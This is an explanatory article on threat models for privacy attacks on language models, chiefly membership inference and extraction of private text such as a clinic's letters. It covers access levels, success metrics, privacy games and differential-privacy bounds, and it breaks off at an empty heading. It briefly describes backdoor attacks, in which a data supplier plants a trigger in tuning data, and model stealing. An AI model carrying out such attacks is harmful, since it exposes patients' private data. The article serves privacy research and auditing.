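# Threat models for attacks on pre-trained, fine-tuned and prompt-tuned language models

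## Where private text sits in a language model, and what a threat model states

In computer security, a threat model states what an attacker wants and what the attacker has to work with. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of what needs protecting is text. Developers build these models from enormous collections of documents, companies adapt them with their own documents, and users paste in more. Some of those documents are confidential. An outsider who can use the finished model may be able to work out that a particular document went into it, or even get the model to reproduce the document. Success depends heavily on how the document went in and on what the outsider already has, so a claim that a model "leaks" or is "private" means little without a description of the attacker.

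### Next-token probabilities and the loss of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Training uses the same computation on existing text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

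The standard measure of fit is the loss. For a text of n tokens, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a critical review of attacks on language models, write it as

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token k | all tokens before k)

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true token. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens of a letter the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With natural logarithms the loss is 1.39. After training on that letter the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.48.

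Many attacks look for traces of this drop in loss. But a text can also have a low loss because it is predictable. "Yours sincerely" has a low loss in any competent model, whether or not the model was trained on the letter it comes from. Better attacks therefore correct for how predictable a text is, for example by comparing its loss with that under a second model.

### Four places for one letter

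A letter from a clinic's cardiologist to a family doctor, containing a patient's name and diagnosis, can end up in a language model in four ways.

The letter can enter a model during pre-training, the initial training on general text that produces the base model. This can happen without anyone at the clinic intending it, if somebody posts the letter online and a crawler collects it. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi et al., 2023) points out that people can make someone else's private information public, sometimes maliciously, and that people also share information for a narrow purpose without expecting a model to train on it. The letter is then a tiny part of the training data. Pre-training for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, drew on about 45 terabytes of text. Any trace the letter leaves is spread through all the weights and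 mixed with the traces of everything else. The base model also has the widest possible audience, since anyone can download and inspect the weights if the developer publishes them, and anyone with an account can send queries if the developer sells access instead.

The clinic might also fine-tune a base model, which means continuing its training on the clinic's own letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the base weights fixed and trains small additions to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 80,000 new numbers and leaves the original 25 million unchanged. *LoRA* (2021), the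 paper that introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters on GPT-3. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes using LoRA in medicine to train a 13-billion-parameter model, with r = 8 and under 1% of the weights trained.

With LoRA, the letter's trace is in that small update. With full fine-tuning, it is in all the weights again, but the model was trained on the letter late, alongside perhaps only a few thousand others. Smith and colleagues note that fine-tuning sets are more likely than pre-training sets to be private, and that large models are least likely to forget the details of their most recent training examples. The people who can query the result are usually the clinic's staff, patients if there is a portal, and possibly other customers of the vendor who did the tuning. Any of them who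 can also obtain the base model can compare the two models, and the difference between them comes from the adaptation.

A soft prompt confines the trace of private text further, to a short run of vectors. In an ordinary prompt, the model turns each token of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors in a soft prompt need not correspond to any words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) learn these vectors from any number of labelled examples, using the same gradient procedure that trains weights, while the model itself stays frozen. They present this as a simplification of prefix tuning, which places trained vectors at every layer. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, experiments covered soft prompts of 1 to 150 vectors, and an 11-billion-parameter model did as well on a standard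 test suite with 5 vectors as with 150.

Suppose the clinic tunes a soft prompt to sort incoming letters by urgency. Training on all the letters adjusts only perhaps 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 82,000 numbers in total. That is still enough to hold something private, such as a ten-digit phone number. People who use the sorting tool normally see its answers but not the vectors.

Finally, the clinic can paste the letter into the prompt as an in-context example, a sample of good work that precedes each new request. This doesn't change the model's weights, because no training takes place. The letter sits in the prompt word for word, alongside very few others because the prompt has limited room. *Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 4 in-context examples, 300 records for LoRA and 800 for a soft prompt to reach comparable performance on DBPedia, a task of sorting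 texts into 14 classes. One record is therefore a quarter of the in-context data but 1/800 of the soft prompt's training data. Newer models accept far longer prompts, so they can take more than 4 examples. Everyone who uses the application queries a model whose prompt contains the letter, and the developer relies on users not seeing it.

### What attackers try to do

Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in the training, tuning or prompt data. The attacker must already hold the candidate text, but learning that it was in the data can reveal further information. If the clinic tuned its model only on patients with one rare heart disease, anyone who can show that a patient's referral letter was in the set learns the patient's diagnosis. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar example,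 a medical study of people with a rare disease (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Membership inference also has uses that are not hostile. Meeus and colleagues find that early work was mostly about privacy and security, while later authors increasingly want to detect copyrighted books or leaked test questions in pre-training data.

In practice, a membership attack uses the model to compute a score for a text, and the attacker calls the text a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The text is typically 256 tokens or fewer and counts as a member if it occurs in any training document. The clinic's standard opening paragraph is therefore a member, but it occurs in so many documents that identifying it as one reveals nothing about a particular patient.

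Extraction means making a model output text from its training, tuning or prompt data. The attacker doesn't need to have the text beforehand, but knowing part of it helps. As NIST puts it, "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract." An attacker can also combine extraction with membership testing, by having the model generate a large amount of text and then testing which passages came from that data.

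Two further attacks concern security more than privacy. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants hidden behaviour in a model and chooses a trigger, such as a rare word, that activates it. Model stealing means querying a model to build a working copy or recover its parameters.

### The parts of a threat model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. For private text in language models, it helps to use slightly different categories and specify the attacker's goal, the stage at which the data entered, the attacker's access to the model, their auxiliary data (whatever they hold besides the model), and any power they have over training.

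In one example of a threat model, an insurer has a copy of the cardiologist's letter and wants to know whether the clinic fine-tuned its assistant on that letter. The insurer has a patient's login and sees only the text the assistant generates. It also has a few hundred letters from other clinics that it knows were not in the tuning set, and it took no part in the tuning.

Changing any one entry in the threat model changes the problem. Without the letter, the insurer cannot test for membership, but it can still attempt extraction. With the model's weights, it can compute the letter's exact loss as often as it likes. If the attacker is instead a contractor who supplies some of the tuning letters, the contractor could plant a backdoor.

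An attacker's access can differ between two stages of the same attack, so a table with a single "access" entry for each attack would omit that difference. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) sets out one threat model for several attacks and records where each attack originates and where the attacker exploits it. The backdoor attacker has full access during training, to plant the behaviour, and afterwards needs only to query the model. The membership attacker has only query access, plus knowledge of the distribution the data came from.

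### Three levels of access, and the trouble with "black-box"

An attacker with weight access sees the model's parameters. One with probability access can send text and get back token probabilities, while one with text-only access gets only generated text. Weight access is rarer, but it happens. Smith and colleagues list insiders and publicly released models among the plausible cases.

Most of the literature instead uses "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box", but authors disagree on what these terms mean. Meeus and colleagues call an attacker who sees the model's logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) black-box, and one who sees only text "no-box". Wen and colleagues also use black-box for an attacker who receives predicted words with their probabilities. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) calls an attacker who sees probabilities grey-box and reserves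 black-box for one who sees only text, as does *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) calls any attack that needs losses or logits white-box.

| Source | Weights | Token probabilities | Generated text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues | white-box | black-box | no-box |
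| Smith and colleagues | white-box | black-box | no separate label |
| Wen and colleagues | not used | black-box | not used for membership |
| Yi and Li | not used | grey-box | black-box |
| Hallinan and colleagues | white-box | white-box | black-box |

So the same attack can carry all three labels. Min-K%, which scores a text by its least probable tokens, is black-box in the review by Meeus and colleagues, grey-box for Yi and Li, and white-box for Hallinan and colleagues. Comparing "black-box" results across these papers therefore means comparing attackers with different capabilities.

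Some definitions use different criteria. NIST defines white-, grey- and black-box access by how much the attacker knows about the whole system, so its white-box attacker also knows the training data, which would leave a membership attacker with nothing to find out. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, a survey by Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), defines grey-box access as a partial view of the model's internals, perhaps with a way to customise the model through a set interface. None of these definitions is wrong, exactly, but the label alone is not a reliable guide to what the attacker saw.

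The boundary between probability access and text-only access is also not sharp, because an attacker who sees only text can estimate a word's probability by asking for the next word many times and counting how often the true word appears. Yi and Li build their attack on this idea, but also give credit for words of similar meaning. They draw 100 samples for each word, or about 3,100 for a 32-word text, and then a second batch with known non-members placed before the text, for comparison. For commercial models they cut the 100 to 10 to save money. With probability access, one pass through the model gives the likelihood of the whole text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* names this repeated sampling as a limitation common to such attacks. Text-only access therefore restricts the attacker partly by making the attack more expensive, so a threat model that allows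 it should also state how many queries the attacker can make.

### Measuring success

A membership attack returns a score, so its results depend on where the attacker sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members that the attacker flags as members.

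AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate (FPR), summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Two attacks with the same AUC can pose very different threats. Suppose an attack recognises 10% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. It is a serious threat to that 10% of patients, and it catches about 11% of members at an FPR of 1%, yet its AUC is only 0.55. A second attack might produce scores that follow the same bell curve for members and non-members, with the members' scores shifted very slightly upwards. It can also have an AUC of 0.55, but it catches fewer than 2% of members at an FPR of 1% and poses little threat to any particular patient.

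This is why many authors report the TPR at a low fixed FPR, often 1%. Measuring this requires a reasonable number of non-members. In their tests on commercial models, Yi and Li had 120 non-members and set 10 aside for the attack itself, so a single false alarm among the remaining 110 gives an FPR of 0.9%. They report the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

Neither AUC nor TPR answers the question that the insurer would ask, which is how likely a flagged letter is to be a real member. That is precision, and it depends on how common members are among the candidates. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the formula

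precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR)

where γ is the number of non-members per member in the candidate pool.

If an attack with a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1% is run on 10,000 letters, half of which are members, it flags 500 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, for a precision of 500/550, or about 91%. If only one letter in a hundred is a member, it flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, and precision falls to about 9%. The attack, the model, and the TPR and FPR that a paper would report are the same in both cases.

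Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the attacks look better. Jayaraman and colleagues consider this balance unrealistic for most situations in which membership could hurt someone. In their example of an epidemic, the members are patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms, and the non-members are the rest of the city. They calculate that with 100 non-members per member, an attack that catches 99% of members at a false positive rate of 1% is right only about half the time when it flags someone.

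An even split does occur, though. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies, each on patients with a different condition, but not which one, and who can query models from both. This attacker starts with 50:50 odds, so the 91% figure is the relevant one.

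## Threat models written as games

A threat model written in prose, like the one for the insurer, leaves gaps. It doesn't specify how someone testing the insurer's attack would choose the letters, or how often the insurer must be right for the attack to count as a success. Researchers close such gaps by writing the threat model as a game, a method they took from cryptography. A challenger trains a model and keeps a secret, and an attacker tries to guess the secret from what the rules let it see. Every step is explicit, so the attacker's chance of winning is a definite number, and researchers can sometimes prove an upper limit on it.

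### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, introduced the standard game for membership inference. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) restate it as a short program in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, a review of such games. With the clinic's letters as the data, it runs like this:

1. The challenger draws n letters at random from a distribution, here all the letters the clinic might write. These are the training set.
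2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a letter at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh letter from the distribution. The result is the challenge text.
4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The attacker receives the model, the challenge text, the training algorithm, the distribution and n, and guesses how the coin fell.

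On tails, the fresh letter might already be in the training set by coincidence. Some later games rule this out, but Yeom and colleagues explain why doing so creates a problem. Suppose half the letters the clinic sends are the same appointment reminder, so the training set almost certainly contains it. If the challenger had to avoid training letters on tails, a reminder would nearly always mean heads, and an attacker could gain a large advantage without looking at the model. Under the original rules, a reminder is equally likely on heads and on tails, so any advantage must come from the model.

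The usual measure of success is the advantage:

advantage = 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1

The attacker's advantage equals TPR − FPR. Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. An attack with a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1% guesses correctly 54.5% of the time, so its advantage is 0.09. When members and non-members are not equally common, Salem and colleagues measure success against the best guess without the model. If that guess is right with probability G, the advantage is (Pr[correct guess] − G) / (1 − G). With one member per hundred candidates, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 99% of the time and has no advantage.

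As written, the game gives the attacker access to the model's weights. To represent weaker access, the challenger can keep the model and answer queries, with a limit on their number if necessary. The game also lets the attacker know the data distribution, draw fresh letters from it and train shadow models on them, which is more than most outsiders could do.

### Average, individual and worst-case risk

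In the game above, the challenger picks the challenge text at random, so the advantage measures the average risk, which can hide a high risk to a particular text. Suppose a model memorises one unusual letter out of 1,000 and retains no trace of the others. When the coin lands heads, the challenger picks the unusual letter only once in 1,000 games on average, so the best attacker's advantage is about 0.001.

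A patient worried about that one letter would want a game in which it is always the challenge text. The coin then has to decide something else, since otherwise the right answer could be built into the attacker. Salem and colleagues use an equivalent version of the game that allows a fixed challenge, in which the challenger draws n − 1 letters and the coin decides whether the challenge letter or some other letter is added last. This version measures individual risk, and the advantage is 1 when the unusual letter is the challenge.

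If the attacker may choose the challenge, the game measures the worst case. The attacker will pick the unusual letter, or invent an even more unusual one that no model could predict without training on it. Auditors usually prefer this version because a low advantage then applies to everybody, including outliers. The rules can treat the rest of the training set in the same three ways: random, given or chosen by the attacker.

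All these probabilities are taken over many hypothetical training runs, but a patient who accuses the clinic can point to only one finished model. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) study a game in which the challenger always produces the same model. They show that the model's owner can often answer a correct accusation with a forged training log. The owner replaces each training batch containing the disputed record with one that lacks it but changes the weights in nearly the same way, and anyone can check the resulting log. This worked for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but it failed for outliers.

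This result weakens membership scores as proof in court, but less than it might seem. A forged log shows that training without the record could have produced this model, but not that this was at all likely, and the game measures likelihood. Kong and colleagues worked with image classifiers, so it is unclear how easily the owner of a large language model could forge such a log.

### Which protections carry over to other attacks

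Salem and colleagues write four other goals as games. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and wants a missing detail, such as the diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker wants a whole record and already has all the other records. In property inference, the attacker wants a statistic about the data, such as the share of patients who smoke. In a differential privacy (DP) distinguishing game, the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one record and guesses which one the challenger used.

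One way to compare the games is to convert an attacker in one into an attacker in another. For example, someone with an attribute attack can run it on a candidate letter with the diagnosis hidden, and answer "member" if it recovers the right diagnosis. This membership attack has the same advantage as the attribute attack, so a model that resists all membership attacks must therefore resist attribute inference too.

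| If a model resists | it must also resist | but it may still be open to |
|---|---|---|
| DP distinguishing | membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction | property inference |
| Membership inference | attribute inference | reconstruction, DP distinguishing, property inference |
| Attribute inference | membership inference (weakly) | reconstruction, DP distinguishing, property inference |
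| Reconstruction | membership and attribute inference (very weakly) | DP distinguishing, property inference |
| Property inference | none of the others | all of the others |

The implication is weak because turning a membership attack into an attribute attack divides the advantage by the number of values the attribute can take. If there are 1,000 possible diagnoses, limiting attribute inference to an advantage of 0.0005 only limits membership inference to 0.5. For reconstruction, the divisor is the number of possible records. That might be tolerable for four-digit PINs, but text has so many possible values that the implication is useless.

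A model can resist membership inference and still be open to reconstruction, which sounds much harder, because the two attackers start with different knowledge. The reconstruction attacker knows every training record but one, while the membership attacker has a random text and no other training records. Salem and colleagues prove that resistance to membership inference does imply resistance to reconstruction if the membership attacker also knows the rest of the dataset. So a failed membership attack is no evidence that an attacker who knows more of the training data would fail to recover text.

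### What differential privacy guarantees

The strongest protection in the table, resistance to DP distinguishing, is what differential privacy provides. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each training example can move the weights in one step and then adding random noise. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger privacy. δ (delta) allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

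The limit on membership inference takes one step. Let D contain the letter and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) uses this inequality to bound the advantage. Applying the definition to the models for which the attacker would answer "non-member" gives a further limit, and *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states the two together:

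TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − δ − FPR)

These limits also cap the AUC. Suppose δ is small enough to ignore, and plot TPR against FPR. The limits become two straight lines. One starts at the bottom left corner and climbs steeply, with slope e^ε, and the other runs into the top right corner with slope e^−ε. They cross where FPR = 1/(1 + e^ε). Call this value f. The TPR at the crossing is then 1 − f. No attack's curve can rise above the lines, so its AUC is at most the area under them. To the left of the crossing, that is a triangle with area f(1 − f)/2. To the right, it is a trapezium with area (1 − f)(2 − f)/2. The two add up to 1 − f, and so

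maximum AUC = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest AUC | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.731 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.953 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 | 0.999 |

With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, even the best possible attacker can barely do better than guessing, while the guarantee at ε = 8 permits an almost perfect attack. The maximum AUC equals the highest possible chance of a correct guess in a game with a fair coin, a limit that appears in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024).

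Several papers tightened the bound to reach the figures in the last column. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, which is 1.72 at ε = 1 and so sets no limit, because the advantage cannot exceed 1. *That which we call private* lowered this to 0.63 for negligible δ. The current value of 0.46 comes from a bound that Salem and colleagues call the tightest known. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), this bound holds even if the attacker chooses the dataset and the challenge texts, and an attacker can reach it in some cases.

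A high upper bound on attack success doesn't mean that real attacks come close to it. The differential privacy (DP) guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows every other record, and few attackers do. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* considers an attacker who knows 2n candidate records, a random half of which were used for training. It constructs an algorithm that satisfies DP for no finite ε but still limits this attacker as tightly as ε = 0.69 would. So a model with ε = 8 may be quite safe from a particular attacker, but the value of ε alone doesn't establish that.

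Auditors use the inequality in reverse, to derive a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. If an attack reaches a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1%, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3. A developer's claim that ε = 1 would then be wrong, provided the audit included enough trials to measure these rates reliably. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes this method for checking DP software. A failed attack gives no upper limit on ε.

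DP lets a model learn from private data, as long as the model doesn't depend much on any one record. If 500 letters mention the same dosage rule, the model can learn it. The stricter requirement that users learn nothing from the training data would defeat the purpose of training. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, write games for whole AI systems and conclude that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with usefulness. They recommend leaving private data out, or fine-tuning on it and restricting the outputs to people with permission to see the data. Restricting the outputs may suit the clinic's staff assistant, but it rules out a portal for patients.

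### A game with two training stages

Yeom and colleagues' game has a single training step, while the clinic's assistant went through pre-training and then adaptation. The cardiologist's letter could have entered at either stage, or at both. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, therefore use two coins:

1. The challenger flips coins a and b, each of which comes up 0 or 1.
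2. The challenger pre-trains a base model, and adds the letter to the pre-training data if a = 1.
3. The challenger adapts the base model, and adds the letter to the adaptation data if b = 1.
4. The attacker receives the letter and one or both models, and guesses a, b or both.

They define four audits, which differ in which models the attacker receives and what they already know. In each audit, the attacker chooses between a null hypothesis and an alternative. The last column of the table below shows whether DP during adaptation limits the attack, as inferred from the definition of DP.

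| Audit | Models received | Prior knowledge | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Limited by DP adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | base | none | a = 0 | a = 1 | no |
| Adaptation | adapted | none | b = 0 | b = 1 | yes |
| Joint | both | letter not in pre-training data | (a, b) = (0, 0) | (0, 1) | yes |
| Joint | both | letter in pre-training data | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | yes |
| Joint | both | letter in both sets or neither | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |
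| Pre-training after adaptation | both | letter not in adaptation data | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | no |

Suppose the insurer computes the letter's loss under the clinic's assistant and gets 0.48. In the adaptation audit the insurer has only the assistant, and can't tell whether the clinic tuned it on the letter or a crawler had already collected the letter for the base model's training data. In a joint audit the insurer also has the base model. If the letter's loss under the base model is 1.39, the drop happened during adaptation, but if it is 0.50, adaptation contributed very little. Even a large drop during adaptation doesn't prove that the clinic tuned the assistant on the letter, because tuning on other letters in the same house style would also lower the loss. The insurer still has to compare it with the drop for similar letters that the clinic didn't use.

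DP adaptation protects only the adaptation data. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes with ε = 0.1, but the letter was on the open web and the developer pre-trained the base model without DP. The guarantee limits what the assistant reveals about whether the clinic used the letter for tuning, but not what the assistant reveals about whether the letter was in the pre-training data, or how much of its text the assistant can reproduce. Noise during adaptation may obscure some of what the base model memorised, but DP adaptation doesn't guarantee this.

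The audit that compares (0, 0) with (1, 1) shows how this can defeat the purpose of the guarantee. If the letter could only have reached the web through a leak of the clinic's whole tuning set, anyone who detects it in the base model knows that it was also in the tuning set, however small the clinic's ε. This can't happen in the adaptation audit because the challenger flips the two coins independently, but real documents don't enter the two sets independently.

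The guarantee is also the same whether or not the adaptation data resembles the pre-training data, though Marek and colleagues measured more leakage when it did.

### When the text is only in the prompt

The game for in-context examples has no second training step. The challenger fills a prompt with k examples, and a coin flip determines whether the challenge text is one of them. The attacker then queries the application. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) assumes that the prompt stays the same between requests and that the attacker knows the correct answer for the challenge text, such as a letter's true urgency. In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024), the attacker also sees the probability of each possible answer.

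Here the weights are the same whichever way the coin falls, so an attacker who has only the weights has an advantage of exactly 0. The weights become useful when the attacker also has the application's answers, since the attacker can run the same model with and without the letter in a made-up prompt and see which version behaves like the application. Experiments also take far less compute, because each new flip of the coin requires a few queries instead of a training run. Coin a still matters, because the letter may have been in the base model's pre-training data, which can make the application answer as if the letter were in its prompt.

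Many services keep a pool of examples and retrieve the ones most similar to each new request, instead of using a fixed prompt. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) define a member as an example in this pool. If the service chose 4 examples at random from a pool of 1,000, a given letter in the pool would be in the prompt for 0.4% of requests. With retrieval, an attacker who submits the letter will probably cause the service to add the stored copy to the prompt. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a paraphrase would probably work too, and they test their attacks with paraphrases.

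People can query a model trained with DP as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. But if private text sits in a prompt or a pool, every answer may reveal a little more, so the noise has to go into the answers or the retrieval, and each query uses up part of a privacy budget. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) examines services that add noise to the similarity scores and give each account its own budget. Accounts can get around the per-account limit by combining their results, and the effective ε for k accounts grows with the square root of k. If each account has ε = 1, ten together reach about 3.16 and fifty about 7.07. The AUC ceiling rises from 0.73 for one account to roughly 0.96 for ten and 0.999 for fifty. The analysis covers only which documents the service retrieves, so any leakage from the generated answers is additional.

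*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) combines the answers from ten prompts that each contain two private in-context examples. One attack reached an AUC of about 0.6 or less at ε = 1, 3 and 8, well below the corresponding ceilings of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.9997. But combining the answers without any DP guarantee also lowered the AUC to 0.592 in one setting, so the combining itself seems to provide much of the protection, at least against that attack.

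### What counts as the same text

All these games assume that a text either was in the data or was not. This is usually easy to decide for a row in a hospital database, but harder for text, because people quote, copy and rephrase it.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the problem on the Pile, a public collection of pre-training text with a separate test set. For texts in the test set, which are officially non-members, they calculated the share of seven-word sequences that also occur in the training set. Even after the Pile's creators had removed duplicate documents, the average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for biomedical papers from PubMed Central, and 76.9% for code from GitHub. A model has therefore trained on large parts of many "non-members".

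Excluding non-members with high overlap makes attacks appear much more successful. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of one attack on the PubMed Central texts rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But the members and non-members no longer come from the same distribution, so the game is easier for the attacker. Duan and colleagues advise against altering benchmarks in this way.

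They also tried the reverse, making small changes to real members. In texts of up to 200 words, they replaced a single token with a random one, and they set each attack's threshold so that it flagged 10% of real non-members. An attack using a reference model flagged at most 0.7% of the altered members, and an attack using only the loss flagged none. Replacing 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning raised detection slightly, but the loss attack still flagged only about 2.5%. The attacks were right under the rules of the game to leave the altered texts unflagged, since they were not in the training data, but a letter about a patient gives away just as much with one word changed.

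DP has a similar weakness, because it limits the influence of a single record and gives weaker protection to a fact that appears in several. With δ = 0, changing m records multiplies ε by up to m. If ten letters repeat the same diagnosis, ε = 0.1 for each letter becomes ε = 1 for the diagnosis, and the AUC ceiling rises from 0.525 to 0.731.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice of unit. Marek and colleagues joined all their adaptation texts together and cut the result into chunks of 256 tokens, so their ε applies to one chunk. A letter of 1,000 tokens can touch five chunks. The privacy loss from replacing it with another letter of the same length could be as high as 5ε, and a letter of a different length would also shift every later chunk. At ε = 0.1 per chunk, one letter has ε = 0.5 and an AUC ceiling of 0.62. For a patient with twenty such letters, ε could be as high as 10, which is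 practically no guarantee. These are worst-case figures, but a reader who assumed that ε = 0.1 applied to each patient would greatly overestimate the guarantee.

Some games cover more than a single record. Salem and colleagues describe one in which the attacker holds all of a person's records and guesses whether the training set included them. They connect it to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which concern a person's data as a whole. The attacker's task is easier than with a single record because the attacker can combine evidence from many texts. In another variant, the attacker knows only what the person's texts are generally like.

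When the target is a whole collection, such as a clinic's archive, membership inference becomes harder to separate from property inference. Salem and colleagues analyse a game in which members come from one source and non-members from another. They prove that the attacker's advantage is at most the best membership advantage plus the best property inference advantage. The insurer is in this position if its known non-members all come from other clinics. A high score may then mean only that the assistant was tuned on letters in this clinic's style, not that a particular patient's letter was among them. DP doesn't limit this kind of inference, so the insurer could get a high AUC from a model with ε = 0.1 without violating the guarantee. However, evidence about the source may be what a clinic needs if it suspects a vendor of using its archive without permission.

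Duan and colleagues suggest a game in which a text counts as a member if it is close enough in meaning to a text in the training data. The threshold would have to be chosen according to the harm. Any paraphrase that keeps the name and diagnosis matters to a patient, but a publisher trying to prove copying may need a text much closer to the original wording.

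## What the attacker holds besides the model

In the standard membership game, the attacker can draw unlimited fresh letters from the clinic's own distribution. The insurer has only a copy of one letter and a few hundred letters from other clinics. Attacks that work well with unlimited letters from the clinic often work poorly with data like the insurer's, so a threat model has to describe the attacker's auxiliary data as carefully as its access to the model.

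### What each kind of data is for

A membership attacker needs candidate texts to test. The insurer has only one, but an attacker who combines extraction with membership testing can generate candidates. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* describes a reconstruction attack that does this.

Known non-members help the insurer set the threshold. With 300 of them, it can choose the score that only three exceed, for an estimated FPR of 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The estimate also applies only to letters from other clinics. This clinic's unused letters share its house style, so the attack will probably flag more of them by mistake.

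Similar data and reference models help the attacker estimate how the target would have scored a text without training on it. An attacker with enough similar data can train shadow models, and one without it may use someone else's model as the reference. Known members, which are texts the attacker knows were in the training data, show how the target scores text it did train on.

An attacker attempting extraction benefits from having a prefix or a partial record. Any patient knows the clinic's letterhead and usual opening, and a relative may know the patient's name and appointment date. But the more text the attacker supplies, the weaker a correct continuation is as evidence that the target memorized the record, because any competent model can complete a standard sentence about aspirin. If a reference model continues the prefix in the same way, the target may have produced the continuation without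 memorizing it.

How easily an outsider can get each of these depends on the stage at which the private text entered.

| Auxiliary data | Pre-training | Fine-tuning or soft prompt | In-context examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate texts | easy to get for public text | senders and recipients have copies | senders and recipients have copies |
| Similar data | plentiful | scarce in confidential fields | scarce, but a handful may be enough |
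| Reference models | other public models, which may share training text | the base model, if public | the same model with a made-up prompt |
| Known non-members | texts written after training ended | letters from elsewhere, or invented ones | letters from elsewhere, or invented ones |
| Known members | famous public texts, such as Wikipedia articles | insiders, suppliers of data, or a leak | insiders or a leak |
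| Prefixes and partial records | the public part of a document | letterheads, names and dates | letterheads, names and dates |

Shadow models are hard to train at both the pre-training and fine-tuning stages. Anyone can collect web text, but pre-training even one imitation of a large model costs roughly as much as pre-training the original. Fine-tuning with LoRA is cheap, but it requires data similar to the target's, and few outsiders have, for example, thousands of cardiology letters.

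### Why raw loss misleads

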